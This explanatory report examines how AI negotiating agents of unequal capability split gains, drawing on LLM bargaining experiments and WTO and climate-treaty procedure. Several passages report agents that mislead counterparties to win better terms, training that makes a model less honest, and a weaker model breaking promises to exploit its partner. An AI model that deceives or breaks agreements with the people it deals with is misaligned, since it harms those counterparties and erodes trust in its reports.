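# Which negotiation procedures protect weaker parties when AI agents bargain with unequal capability

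## What makes an AI agent a weaker bargainer, and what can a procedure change?

In automated negotiation, software settles the terms of a deal for a principal, the person, firm or state bound by the result. Large language models allow this software to bargain in ordinary prose over almost anything, and big companies already use it. Walmart, for example, uses AI agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). Increasingly, the other side uses an agent too. The two agents are seldom equally capable, and the more capable one often gets the better deal.

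Diplomats also bargain with unequal resources. At a treaty conference, a country that can afford to send only two people negotiates with countries that send hundreds. Over the decades, states have developed rules about who must agree, who may form groups, who writes the text and when each issue is discussed. Some of those rules might protect the weaker side when AI agents bargain. To judge them, we first need to know what makes an agent weaker and how much it loses as a result.

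### One sale

Suppose a seller will not accept less than 40 and a buyer will not pay more than 100. These are their limit prices, the worst prices each can accept without losing by the deal. A limit price depends on the party's fallback, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. The seller might have a standing offer of 40 from someone else, and the buyer might be able to get the same goods elsewhere for 100.

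Any price in between leaves both of them better off, and their gains always add up to 60. This total is the surplus, which is what the agreement is worth to the parties together beyond the sum of their fallbacks. A price of 70 gives each of them 30. If the seller's agent gives in at 50, the seller gets 10 and the buyer gets 50.

The usual reason for treating 70 as the fair point of comparison comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two ideally rational bargainers should expect to get, and laid down three conditions. They do not settle for one agreement when another would be better for both. Striking out options they would not have chosen anyway makes no difference to the result. And if the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally. Only one outcome satisfies all three, namely the one that maximises the product of the parties'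 gains over their fallbacks. In the sale, a price of *p* gives a product of (*p* − 40) × (100 − *p*). That comes to 500 at a price of 50 and to 900 at a price of 70, and no other price does as well as 70. (Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, later showed that one can replace the first condition with a demand that both parties come out ahead of their fallbacks, and the same solution follows.)

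When the parties can pay each other, the Nash solution gives them equal profit. Without money, their gains are harder to compare. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap items such as a book and a pen, and Bill gains 12 while Jack gains 5. Each gain is on a personal scale of satisfaction with arbitrary units, so the figures do not mean that Bill did better. Treaties, which trade fishing rights against deadlines and reporting duties, look more like this swap than like a bargain settled in money.

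Nash also assumed that the bargainers are "equal in bargaining skill". His solution is therefore a good benchmark for the effect of unequal skill, because it gives the price that equally skilled bargainers would reach. It doesn't show the effect of unequal fallbacks, because it takes them as given.

### Two ways of being weak

Suppose the standing offer of 40 falls through, and the goods are worth only 10 to the seller if they stay unsold. The limit price drops to 10, the surplus grows to 90, and the Nash price is now 55. The seller ends up 15 poorer than before, with an agent every bit as good as the buyer's. By the yardstick nothing has gone wrong, since each side gains 45. This seller is weak because of a poor fallback. The seller who had 40 in hand and let the goods go for 50 was weak because of a less capable negotiator. Many parties are weak in both respects, and the prices then look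 like this:

| Seller's limit price | Price if the agents are equally capable | Price if the seller's agent gets only a sixth of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 | 25 |

A rule can help with one weakness without changing the other. If a protocol knew both sides' true limit prices, which is a large assumption, and set the price halfway between them, skill would no longer matter. The worst-placed seller's price would rise from 25 to 55, still below the 70 that a seller with another offer of 40 would get. A rule that instead gave the worst-placed seller time to find that other offer would raise the price from 25 to 50, but the agent would still give away five sixths of the surplus. A safeguard that blocks every price below the seller's limit would change nothing in the table, because all four prices are above that limit.

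Experimenters can vary an agent's bargaining position and its capability separately. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of language models haggling over a house, includes instructions for a "weak buyer" who has small children, a spouse pressing for a move, and no other house in view. A model of any capability can receive those instructions. The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, did poorly as a seller even when the scenario favoured it.

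A less capable negotiator is one that gets poor terms for its principal in a given role and against a given opponent, and a model's general test scores are only a rough guide to that. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of agents trading consumer goods, found the side with the weaker model at a disadvantage whether it was buying or selling, which suggests a simple ranking. But Liang and Xu found that the most capable model from Alibaba's Qwen family was the worst seller when it faced other companies' best models, and that how patient each agent was instructed to be affected the split more than anything else in the experiment.

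### Three harms

The worst thing a weak agent can do is accept a losing deal, which leaves its principal worse off than the fallback and which economists call individually irrational. A seller with a limit of 40, for example, would do better to make no deal than to sell for 35. In Liang and Xu's trials, the least capable group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in about a fifth of negotiations. An agent can also break its instructions without making a losing deal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 when its principal had hoped to spend $500. If the phone was worth $950 to that buyer, the buyer still came out slightly ahead. A safeguard against losing deals therefore requires the limit price, which people do not always tell their agents and may not have worked out.

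Harmful exclusion takes at least three parties, some of whom adopt an agreement that leaves another, which they outvoted or never invited, below its own fallback. Nash's model doesn't cover this, because it assumes that neither bargainer can affect the other without consent. Lamp (2013), in *Lawmaking in the Multilateral Trading System*, recounts how American, British and Canadian officials in 1945 discussed settling the terms of post-war trade among a "nucleus" of large trading nations. The Canadians feared that the many small countries would water the terms down, and they worried about how to compel the outsiders to join afterwards. One idea was to make each newcomer strike a bargain with every member in turn, under the threat that the members might otherwise withdraw their tariff cuts from it. A country in that position can no longer keep the status quo. Because the nucleus has made its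 fallback worse, the country may sign terms that it would have refused without the agreement. The prospective outsiders protested when they saw the draft.

Another harm is a small share of the gains, as in the sale at 50, where both sides gain but one gains very little. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade its employees' belongings in several parallel versions of the same market. A stronger model sold one employee's broken folding bike for $65, while a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. If the owner would have accepted $20, both sales left the owner better off, but the weaker agent got $27 less. Small shares are the hardest of these harms to object to, because the party that gets one would be worse off without the deal.

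### What a procedure fixes

A negotiation procedure determines who may propose, who must agree, who drafts the text, who may confer in private, and the order and deadlines of the steps. It does not determine the parties' wealth, their other offers, or outside pressure, meaning threats and rewards that the negotiation's rules don't cover.

Within those bounds, the procedure can matter a great deal. If the buyer in the sale makes a single offer that the seller can only take or leave, the buyer offers 41, and a seller who cares only about money accepts and gains 1. If the seller makes the single offer instead, the price is 99. The two cases differ only in the proposer, the party that decides which offer the other answers, while the agents' fallbacks and skill stay the same. Timing has a similar effect. In the standard model of alternating offers, which Liang and Xu use as their starting point,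 the division depends on which side loses less by waiting.

Treaty conferences have the most elaborate procedures of this kind. The *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024) describes them for diplomats who are new to them. Each state sends a delegation, and the states elect a chair or president to run the meetings. A secretariat, the permanent staff who serve all the members, prepares a provisional agenda with the president's agreement and generally sends it out at least six weeks ahead. The states consider only what is on the agenda, so they also compete over which items it includes.

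A full assembly of delegations is too large to negotiate wording, so the hard issues go to smaller groups. UNFCCC's *Managing the Negotiation Process*, a training module from the secretariat of the UN climate treaty, describes how these groups work. Each group meets three to six times. States give their positions at the first meeting, and two facilitators from the delegations then write a draft for the next meeting and keep revising it. Between meetings, states confer privately in caucuses, which then negotiate from a common position. The Group of 77 and China, the caucus to which most developing countries belong, speaks first in the full assembly.

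The finished text goes back to that assembly for adoption, normally by consensus. The chair asks whether there is agreement and, if no party formally objects, declares the matter decided. Consensus therefore differs from unanimity, which requires every party to vote yes. At the World Trade Organization, only a member present at the meeting can object, so a delegation of two people with six meetings going on at once cannot be present to object in all of them.

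### How far small states resemble weak agents

States are legally equal but have very unequal negotiating capability, which makes them a useful case here. Most UN members are small states, and the International Peace Institute's *Small States and the Multilateral System* (2024) attributes their attachment to international rules to their limited military and economic power. *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* (Klöck and Castro, 2022) uses participant lists from the UN climate talks between 1995 and 2019 to study 112 countries with at most 11 million people. Their delegations averaged 12 people at the main yearly conferences and four at the interim sessions, and ranged from a single person to the 527 Denmark registered when it presided over the Copenhagen conference. By one count cited in the paper, at least 17 meetings took place at the same time at the 2014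 conference.

Much of the trouble, then, is a shortage of staff rather than of skill, and some small states make up for it by using outside experts or sending the same experienced people year after year. But the two shortages are hard to separate. Jones and Deere Birkbeck (2011), in *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, surveyed and interviewed trade negotiators from thirty small states. On average, those states had four officials in the capital working full-time on trade negotiations. They struggled to keep their best people, and 22 of the 31 negotiators interviewed had no clearly defined priorities. These states also had poor fallbacks, because their small markets gave them little to offer and they feared reprisals in trade and aid. An AI agent can also have unclear priorities. Anthropic's agents worked from interviews of less than ten minutes, and one bought its principal a snowboard identical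 to one the person already owned.

Unlike small states, principals who use AI agents are rarely short of staff. A principal who needs an agent in 17 meetings can run 17 copies with some extra computing, so a cap on parallel meetings would help little. Copying a poor bargainer doesn't improve its bargaining, but a better model would, and a principal can switch models in an afternoon, while no foreign ministry can replace its diplomats that quickly. This allows remedies that small states never had. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposals, a baseline service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability, but does not expect either to come easily. One difficulty is that the stronger side can upgrade too, which may preserve the gap in capability that determines the price.

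States also meet again. They held thirty yearly climate conferences between 1995 and 2025, with a further session each summer. At the 2012 conference in Doha, the president brought down the gavel over the objections of three countries. IISD's *What Makes a Successful Environmental Negotiation Possible?* recounts that negotiators lost several days of meetings to the complaints the following June. A chair who expects to face the same states again has a reason to be careful. Two agents that trade a bicycle between strangers have no later meeting, and the injured party may not even know that the deal was unfair. In Anthropic's experiment, people rated the weaker model's deals as fair as the stronger model's. Walmart's suppliers are an intermediate case, because they do come back but most of them need Walmart much more than Walmart needs them.

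AI agents have no equivalent of the legal equality of states. A single small country's objection counts because the rules of procedure give it weight, and the states adopted those rules by consensus. A supplier's agent has no such standing and bargains under whatever protocol the buyer or the platform has chosen. A buyer with the better agent has little reason to choose a protocol that removes that advantage.

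## How much do weaker AI agents lose today, and how?

The clearest measurement of what a better agent is worth comes from a market Anthropic ran for its employees' belongings, because the company assigned the agents at random. In December 2025, it gave 69 employees $100 each, interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and left the trading to their agents. It ran four versions of the market in parallel, two of which used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

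For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average item cost $20.05, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer or seller about an eighth of the price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The price estimates are based on 782 sales and are statistically significant. However, Anthropic notes that the agents chose whom to deal with, so if Opus was better at finding promising partners, the figures overstate what it gained by haggling.

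A loss of an eighth of the price can be a much larger share of the seller's gain. If a seller would have accepted $12 for an item and Opus sells it for $20, the seller gains $8. Getting $2.68 less would reduce that gain by about a third.

The people who did worse because they had Haiku did not notice. Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs, without telling them how the runs differed, and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced. Ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku result. People in an ordinary market see only one result, so they would rarely trigger a safeguard that depends on the weaker side complaining.

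### Smaller shares

Anthropic's participants were colleagues trading spare possessions, and some asked their agents to be friendly. *The Automated but Risky Game* tested a more competitive setting, in which nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate with instructions to get the best price they could. The researchers compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers in the study, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one of the copies. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2% more, and weaker sellers got 7 to 14% less. These percentages are changes in price, not in profit as the researchers describe them, so the sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage.

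In that experiment, the seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer changed the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the old model GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

Liang and Xu found the same imbalance when agents had up to ten rounds to negotiate the quantity of goods and total payment in a supply contract. One set of trials used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. When both agents were GPT-5.2, the seller kept 62% of the surplus and the buyer 38%. Replacing the seller with GPT-5-mini reduced the seller's share by 14 points, to 48%. Replacing the buyer instead reduced the buyer's share by only 3 points, to 35%.

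It isn't clear why. Private information does not explain it, because in the consumer experiment only the seller knew the wholesale cost, while in the supply negotiations only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The pattern also isn't universal, since buyers and sellers in Anthropic's market lost about equally.

These models are all about a year old or older, but newer ones differ just as visibly. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), published in August, had 18 models run an online business for a simulated year and bargain with suppliers for stock. Claude Opus 4.7 won 81% of the possible price reduction, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 won 60%. With a gap of that size in the previous section's sale, where 60 was at stake, the stronger buyer would pay about 51 and the weaker one about 64. The choice of model affected the result about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style did. Almost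 every negotiation ended in a deal, so the models differed mainly in the terms they got.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied how bargaining outcomes change with capability across more than 30 models and 5,000 games. The agents divided up items, bargained over a treaty, or decided together which public projects to fund. The study measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote on models' answers. As capability rose, the agents gained more in total, but the stronger ones also took more from the weaker ones. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models, which suggests that the problem is fairly new and will not go away by itself.

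A thesis from the same project, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), measures exploitation by how far an agent's share exceeds a fair one. It sets the fair share using the Nash bargaining solution for items and treaties. For public projects it uses Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party contributes according to how much it values the project.

In Liang and Xu's pairings of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, a GPT-5-mini seller kept 48% of the surplus against GPT-5.2, compared with 58% against another GPT-5-mini. A larger total did not make up for the smaller share, because the unequal pairs realised about as much of the possible surplus as the equal pairs. Even negotiations between two of the least capable models realised 91% of the possible surplus on average, which left little room for a larger total.

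### How the stronger agent gets more

Some weak agents give their limits away. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers' agents had instructions not to reveal their budget unless they had to. Sellers asked for it early, many buyers answered, and the sellers then built their offers around that figure. Some buyers paid more than the listed retail price. A generous budget hurt buyers even when they didn't reveal it, because agents tended to accept any price within it. Their discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest.

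The house sales in *LLM Rationalis?* show a similar weakness. The seller could accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer could pay up to $235,000, and people typically settled halfway. GPT-4.1-mini often revealed its limit early when it was the seller, and the median price between two copies of it was exactly $225,000, which left the seller no gain. The study also varied each side's fallback and time pressure. GPT-4.1-nano settled at the same median price of $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. A good alternative offer does little for a principal whose agent doesn't use it. These are small models from 2024 and 2025. The study shows how such agents fail, but not how much a stronger opponent would take from them, because both sides always used the same model.

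More capable agents also hold out longer. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the negotiation took 2.46 rounds on average and the seller made $931 in profit, against 2.03 rounds and $680 with the roles reversed. Liang and Xu also told each agent how much to mind delay. At a patience of 0.9, a deal counted for 90% as much if it came one round later, and at 0.4 it counted for 40% as much. In the trials with these two models, the buyer got about 67% of the surplus when it was patient and the seller was impatient, and 26% when the patience was reversed. Reversing the patience therefore moved the split by about 40 points, compared with about 17 for swapping which model sold.

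Liang and Xu also report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the split, but all the factors they examined together explain only about 15% of the total variation. The comparison of 40 points with 17 is the better guide, because the 90% figure comes from negotiations in which both sides had the same model and so cannot measure the effect of a gap in capability.

A principal can easily write any level of patience into a weak agent's instructions, but more patience helped sellers more consistently than buyers. When delay hurt the principal only slightly, all nine models did best on average as sellers with the most patient setting. But five of the nine did better as buyers when their instructions made them less patient than their principals really were, and GPT-4o-mini gained more from this than any other model. Each agent also knew the other's patience, which an opponent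 in a real market would have to guess.

The evidence is mixed on whether lying gets AI agents better deals. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate cases from a business-school course, and found that agents which lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share. This is a correlation between models, and a model that lies more may also bargain better in other ways. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, since claims about costs or rival offers are then hard to check. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) varied who had private information, and found that agents with private information regularly misled the other side but did not get better terms. In one exchange, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The other agents were mildly credulous, but on the whole this did not cost them money.

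### Losing deals

Liang and Xu's three least capable models accepted losing deals in 19.2% of negotiations, despite an explicit instruction to reject any contract that would lose money. The middle group accepted losing deals in 0.6% of negotiations, and the flagships accepted none. Almost all of the least capable group's losing deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which answer without a reasoning step. The third model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasons before answering and accepted losing deals in 2.9% of negotiations.

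The same two models also took part in the consumer experiment and did much better there.

| Model | Supply contracts that lost money for one side | Consumer sales below the seller's cost | Consumer purchases over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |

The consumer experiment was harder in one respect, because one of its five budget levels was below the seller's cost and left no room for a sensible deal. But the agent there only had to compare the price with a limit stated in its instructions, whereas a buyer in the supply negotiations had to work out what an uncertain number of sales would bring in. In 109 of the 138 losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than the goods could be expected to earn. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than the goods cost to make. So these agents mostly got the arithmetic wrong, rather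 than failing to refuse deals they knew were bad. An automatic check on each offer would stop such deals only if it could do the same calculation correctly.

Not every model keeps to simple limits either. In the consumer experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. It sold below cost almost a fifth of the time when the buyer's budget was lower than the seller's cost.

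The models in *PieArena* respected their fallbacks in 95 to 100% of negotiations, partly because Zhu and colleagues first tested whether each model would walk away when no acceptable deal existed and dropped those that didn't. Together, the experiments suggest that losing deals are now mainly a problem for people with old, small or very cheap agents. There may be many such people. *The Automated but Risky Game* gives the example of a shopper whose agent runs on a phone, facing a merchant with a large model in the cloud.

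### More than two parties

An experiment with one buyer and one seller cannot detect harmful exclusion. Anthropic's market had dozens of agents, but anyone left out kept their belongings and their $100, so they were no worse off than before. Missing about two deals was a real loss for people with Haiku agents, but it came from their agents failing to find or close those deals rather than from harmful exclusion.

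Zhang and colleagues ran games with up to ten agents, which is closer to a treaty conference. According to the thesis, early results with more than two agents suggest that the more capable agents' advantage can persist and sometimes grows through coalitions and focal points (outcomes so obvious that everyone expects everyone else to settle on them). Harmful exclusion would also happen through coalitions. But measuring who gets more than a fair share does not show whether anyone ended up below their fallback, so we don't know how often AI agents harm each other this way.

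The two versions of the work seem to conflict on the treaty game. Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining was more stable under differences in capability than the other two games. In the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in diplomatic accords and the division of items. Both could be true if the stronger agent's share is unfair but does not grow much as the capability gap widens, or the results may have changed between versions. Either way, the games differ in what the agents bargain over, so comparing them does not test consensus, caucuses or any other rule that diplomats use.

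### When the weaker model does not lose

A general ranking poorly predicts how flagship models from different companies split the surplus. Liang and Xu had three of them bargain with each other as both buyers and sellers. Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. GPT-5.2 got 55% and 43%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller. Gemini opened with very high demands, while Qwen as a seller tended to add a modest margin to its costs and wait. Swapping which company's model bought and which sold moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as swapping a strong and a weak model from the same company.

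One side still loses in these pairings, but a buyer of AI services could not have predicted which one from a leaderboard. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) similarly argues that better general capabilities will not be enough to make negotiations rational or fair.

Training can also make a small model better at bargaining. *Used Car Salesbots?* trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good personal computer, by rewarding it for getting better terms. The model bargained better but became less honest. When both sides were trained together, they did not learn to compromise. The sellers came out ahead, and the two sides gained less in total than before the training. So training can help a weak agent catch up, but if every agent is trained this way, all of them may be worse off.

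Smaller models do better in some games that don't involve bargaining. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (October 2026) compared open models in five standard strategy games, including an auction and a game of chicken. The smallest version of IBM's Granite 4.1 beat the largest, which is ten times its size, in all five. The comparison uses gains net of costs, so part of the advantage may be that small models are cheap to run. None of the games involves haggling over a price, so the results are only weak evidence of which model would win if one did.

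A less capable agent can take advantage of a more capable one by breaking its promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two agents played a board game in which each needed the other's help to finish. Qwen-3-30B, the weaker model, kept only 6% of its promises to help GPT-4.1. When it moved first, it used GPT-4.1's help to finish and then stopped cooperating. When it moved second, it refused trades that would have benefited both, and GPT-4.1 scored nothing. Once software enforced the agreements, cooperation recovered, and GPT-4.1 raised the weaker model's score although doing so lowered its own somewhat. Enforcement also protected the more capable agent, which gives a stronger party at least one reason to accept common rules.

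There is also little evidence that strong models target weak ones. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied twelve models that ran competing businesses and exchanged messages. The more capable models did not direct more misleading or otherwise improper messages at less capable models than at others, and the most capable models lost the most from competition. However, twelve models is a small sample, and the study examined the agents' messages, not the prices they agreed on. In the price experiments, an agent can leave its opponent with a poor deal without any bad intention, just by asking for more and conceding later.

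### What instructions and extra structure change

A principal with a weak model can at least instruct it well. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the instructions alone. In about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job, agents instructed to be warm reached agreement more often but got less from the agreements they reached, while dominant agents got more. Warmth might therefore be the better choice for a party that would be badly off without a deal, even though it leads to a smaller share.

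Anthropic found no such effect when participants told their agents to bargain hard. After the company accounted for the higher prices these participants had asked for from the start, the instruction made no significant difference to what they sold or what they paid. Preparation may explain the difference between the two findings, since Vaccaro and colleagues' participants could test their instructions against other agents and rewrite them over several days, while Anthropic's agents worked from a wish expressed in a short interview. Good instructions seem to help, but writing them takes time and skill, and people with the weakest agents may not have much of either.

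Zhu and colleagues tested a remedy that requires nothing from the principal. They added a scaffold, which is software that structures a model's work. At each turn, it had the model track what the other side seemed to want and plan its next move. They first had two copies of each model negotiate a job offer and measured their total gains on a scale on which business students averaged 0.87. The scaffold raised Gemini-2.5-Flash from 0.75 to 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.80 to 0.90. GPT-5 showed no detectable change (0.96 to 0.97). When different models bargained with each other, the scaffold also narrowed the gaps between them, especially in negotiations over several issues.

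This is among the more hopeful results for weaker parties, because the stronger side has little to gain from using the same scaffold. A platform could offer it to everyone and still reduce the inequality. But the scaffold also made some models worse at arithmetic. In negotiations over several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were correct 80% of the time without it and 57% with it, perhaps because the model had more to keep track of. GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%. Miscalculation caused the losing deals in the supply experiment, so a scaffold that wins a weak agent a larger share might also lead the agent to accept more contracts that lose money.

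More thinking time is a less dependable remedy. Zhang and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets and found no reliable improvement in what they got from bargaining. Liang and Xu did the same with GPT-5.2, which settled faster but on the same split.

Liang and Xu also tested a rule that a protocol could impose on both sides, letting agents exchange only numerical offers and no written messages. Such a rule might help the weaker side by removing persuasion, bluffing and careless disclosure. Its effect depended on which company made the model. Between two copies of GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%. With Google's two newer models, the seller's share rose, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change. The least capable models realised 88% of the possible surplus under the rule, down from 91%, while the flagships lost less than one percentage point. Both sides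 used the same model in these trials, so the results do not show whether a numbers-only rule would give the weaker side of an unequal pair a better deal.

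## Has consensus protected small states in treaty talks?

On the whole, the right to block decisions seems to have protected small states from some bad agreements but helped them win few good ones. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main rules of international trade, any of the 166 members can stop a decision by objecting to it. Small states have had this power for decades, since the WTO took the practice over in 1995 from its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The WTO's members include both Samoa and the United States, so its history helps show how much a right to refuse helps a party with little other power. None of the remedies that researchers have tried on AI agents gives the weaker side a power that the stronger side has to respect.

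### Silence counts as agreement

The WTO's founding treaty allows a vote when members cannot reach consensus. But *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) finds that members have voted only a few times in thirty years, once to admit Ecuador.

Older international bodies usually required unanimity. Footer (1997), in *The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making*, traces consensus partly to a UN habit of avoiding votes. In 1964, the General Assembly went through a session without voting, reportedly to avoid applying a rule that takes the vote away from countries behind on their dues. The Soviet Union and France were among those countries. The consensus practice that small states now defend therefore comes partly from an effort to accommodate large states.

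Even under unanimity, some states that opposed a decision had to agree to it. Footer cites two legal scholars who called them "'invisible' minorities behind the seeming unanimity". Consensus hides them better, because a member can agree by staying silent or staying away. After hosting the WTO's 2026 ministerial conference, Cameroon complained that at four conferences since 2017, most ministers had gone home after about two days, before the decisions (quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected*, 2026). Officials can stay and object, but they may hesitate to block a deal without their minister.

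Other members can also blame the country that objects. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that members are not equally able to maintain a veto. Srivastava (2026), in *WTO's MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines*, approves of India's decision to block an investment agreement at the 2026 conference, but warns that India should avoid seeming to stand alone. A country with four trade officials and one main export market has more to fear from being the only objector than India, which has about 1.4 billion people.

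### How strong states got their way by consensus

*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) argues that consensus has worked quite differently at the start of trade negotiations than at the end.

Steinberg finds that governments take the consensus rule at face value when they launch trade rounds, the long negotiations that cover many subjects at once. Any government that stands to lose from a proposal objects to it, so the proposals that survive leave nobody worse off. The gains are also roughly even, because every government's consent is equally necessary. Steinberg calls this law-based bargaining.

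But launching a round mostly settles what governments will talk about. They make binding law when they close a round, and Steinberg finds that they have done so through power-based bargaining. Strong states then apply outside pressure, such as threatening to cut off access to their markets. No country formally objects, but the gains are uneven, and some countries may end up worse off than before.

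The Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994 and created the WTO, is the main example. The United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, wanted new obligations on patents, copyright and services, which many developing countries had resisted. In the previous round, countries could choose which of the new side agreements to join, and most developing countries stayed out of most of them. This time, the two powers insisted on a single new treaty that each country had to accept whole. They joined the new treaty and withdrew from the old GATT. A country that refused to join would have remained in the old GATT without the two largest markets, and would have lost its legal right to the low tariffs they had promised.

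Suppose the old GATT was worth 100 to a small exporter, the new treaty 90, and the old GATT without the Americans and Europeans 40. While the old agreement stands, the exporter can refuse the new one and keep 100. Once the two powers leave, refusing would get it only 40, so it signs for 90. Signing is then its better option, but it is worse off than before because the two powers lowered its fallback by leaving. The rules allowed them to do this, since changing GATT's central promise of equal tariff treatment required unanimity, as Footer notes, but a member could leave at short notice.

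Those figures are invented, and it is hard to establish whether the round left any real country worse off. Developing countries also got things they wanted, including an end to quotas on their textile exports. Footer says the move to the WTO went smoothly largely because of the GATT secretariat's efforts and governments' willingness to agree, although a government with no better option would also look willing.

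Strong states kept consensus, although they might have been expected to replace it with votes weighted by economic size, as at the International Monetary Fund, if they could impose their terms. Steinberg's explanation is that when every government can object, each has a reason to reveal what it cannot accept. The large powers that set the agenda can use this information to write a proposal that the others will accept with the least pressure. Consensus also lets every government uphold the principle that states are equal, and Steinberg calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy". A majority vote with one vote per country would have been worse for the large powers, because the many small members could have outvoted them.

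A weak AI agent that explains why it is refusing an offer may similarly reveal its principal's limit price, much as buyers' agents did in *The Automated but Risky Game* when sellers asked about their budgets.

### What developing countries have won by refusing

No one has closed a trade round in that way since 1994. WTO members launched another round in Doha in 2001 but never finished it. At the 2003 ministerial conference in Cancún, African, Caribbean, Pacific and least-developed countries refused to start negotiations on investment, competition policy and government procurement, and the next year members dropped all three from the round. This is probably the clearest case of poor countries using consensus to keep out obligations they did not want. Because they refused together, no single government had to take the blame.

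The veto alone may not explain the change. The exit in the Uruguay Round worked because the United States and the European Community acted together and both wanted the new treaty. A large power that no longer expects much from the WTO doesn't need to force a round to a close. It can press its demands on one country at a time, and the veto doesn't protect that country in bilateral talks.

Most developing members nevertheless want to keep the rule as it is. In May 2024, nine members, among them Singapore, Switzerland and The Gambia, proposed a commitment to "responsible consensus", under which governments would consider the interests of the whole system, compromise and argue from evidence. According to Van den Bossche, the African Group and the ACP group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries responded that consensus was "non-negotiable". They objected to qualifying it in any way, because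 it protects the smallest and poorest members from power politics. Samoa, speaking for the ACP group, granted that the phrase seemed harmless but feared that some members would use it as a first step towards larger changes.

The United States then said it took the phrase to mean that members should tolerate things they do not like but can live with. This probably did not reassure Samoa, because it came from the most powerful member.

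The consensus rule also blocks agreements that these countries want. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that 40 of the ACP group's 64 members take part in an investment agreement that other members have kept out of WTO law by withholding consent. Yet the paper that the group circulated in October 2026 dealt only with limiting the damage such partial agreements might do. The blog describes this as inconsistent, and it may be, but a country can lose a deal to someone else's veto and still reasonably want to keep its own as protection, even if it hopes not to use it.

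### Who uses the veto

The best-known recent refusals came from much larger countries.

| Decision | Who wanted it | Who withheld consent |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the investment agreement to WTO law, 2024–2026 | 131 members by 2026 | India, at times with South Africa and Türkiye |
| Adding an e-commerce agreement to WTO law, February 2025 | 66 members | India, South Africa, Türkiye and a few others |
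| Starting to appoint WTO appeals judges, up to April 2025 | 130 members | The United States |
| Limiting plastic production by treaty, up to December 2026 | About 100 countries | The United States, Saudi Arabia, India and others |

Every country named in the right-hand column has more than 30 million people, while the small states in Klöck and Castro's study of the climate talks had at most 11 million.

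A list of refusals probably understates what small states get from consensus, because a chair who expects a veto may remove the offending clause before anyone objects. Measuring this effect would require finding out what each state wanted before the talks and how close the final text came to it, then comparing small states with large ones. Even that comparison could mislead, because a state whose wishes happen to fall midway between the others' will do well without influencing anyone, and a state that expects to lose may ask for little.

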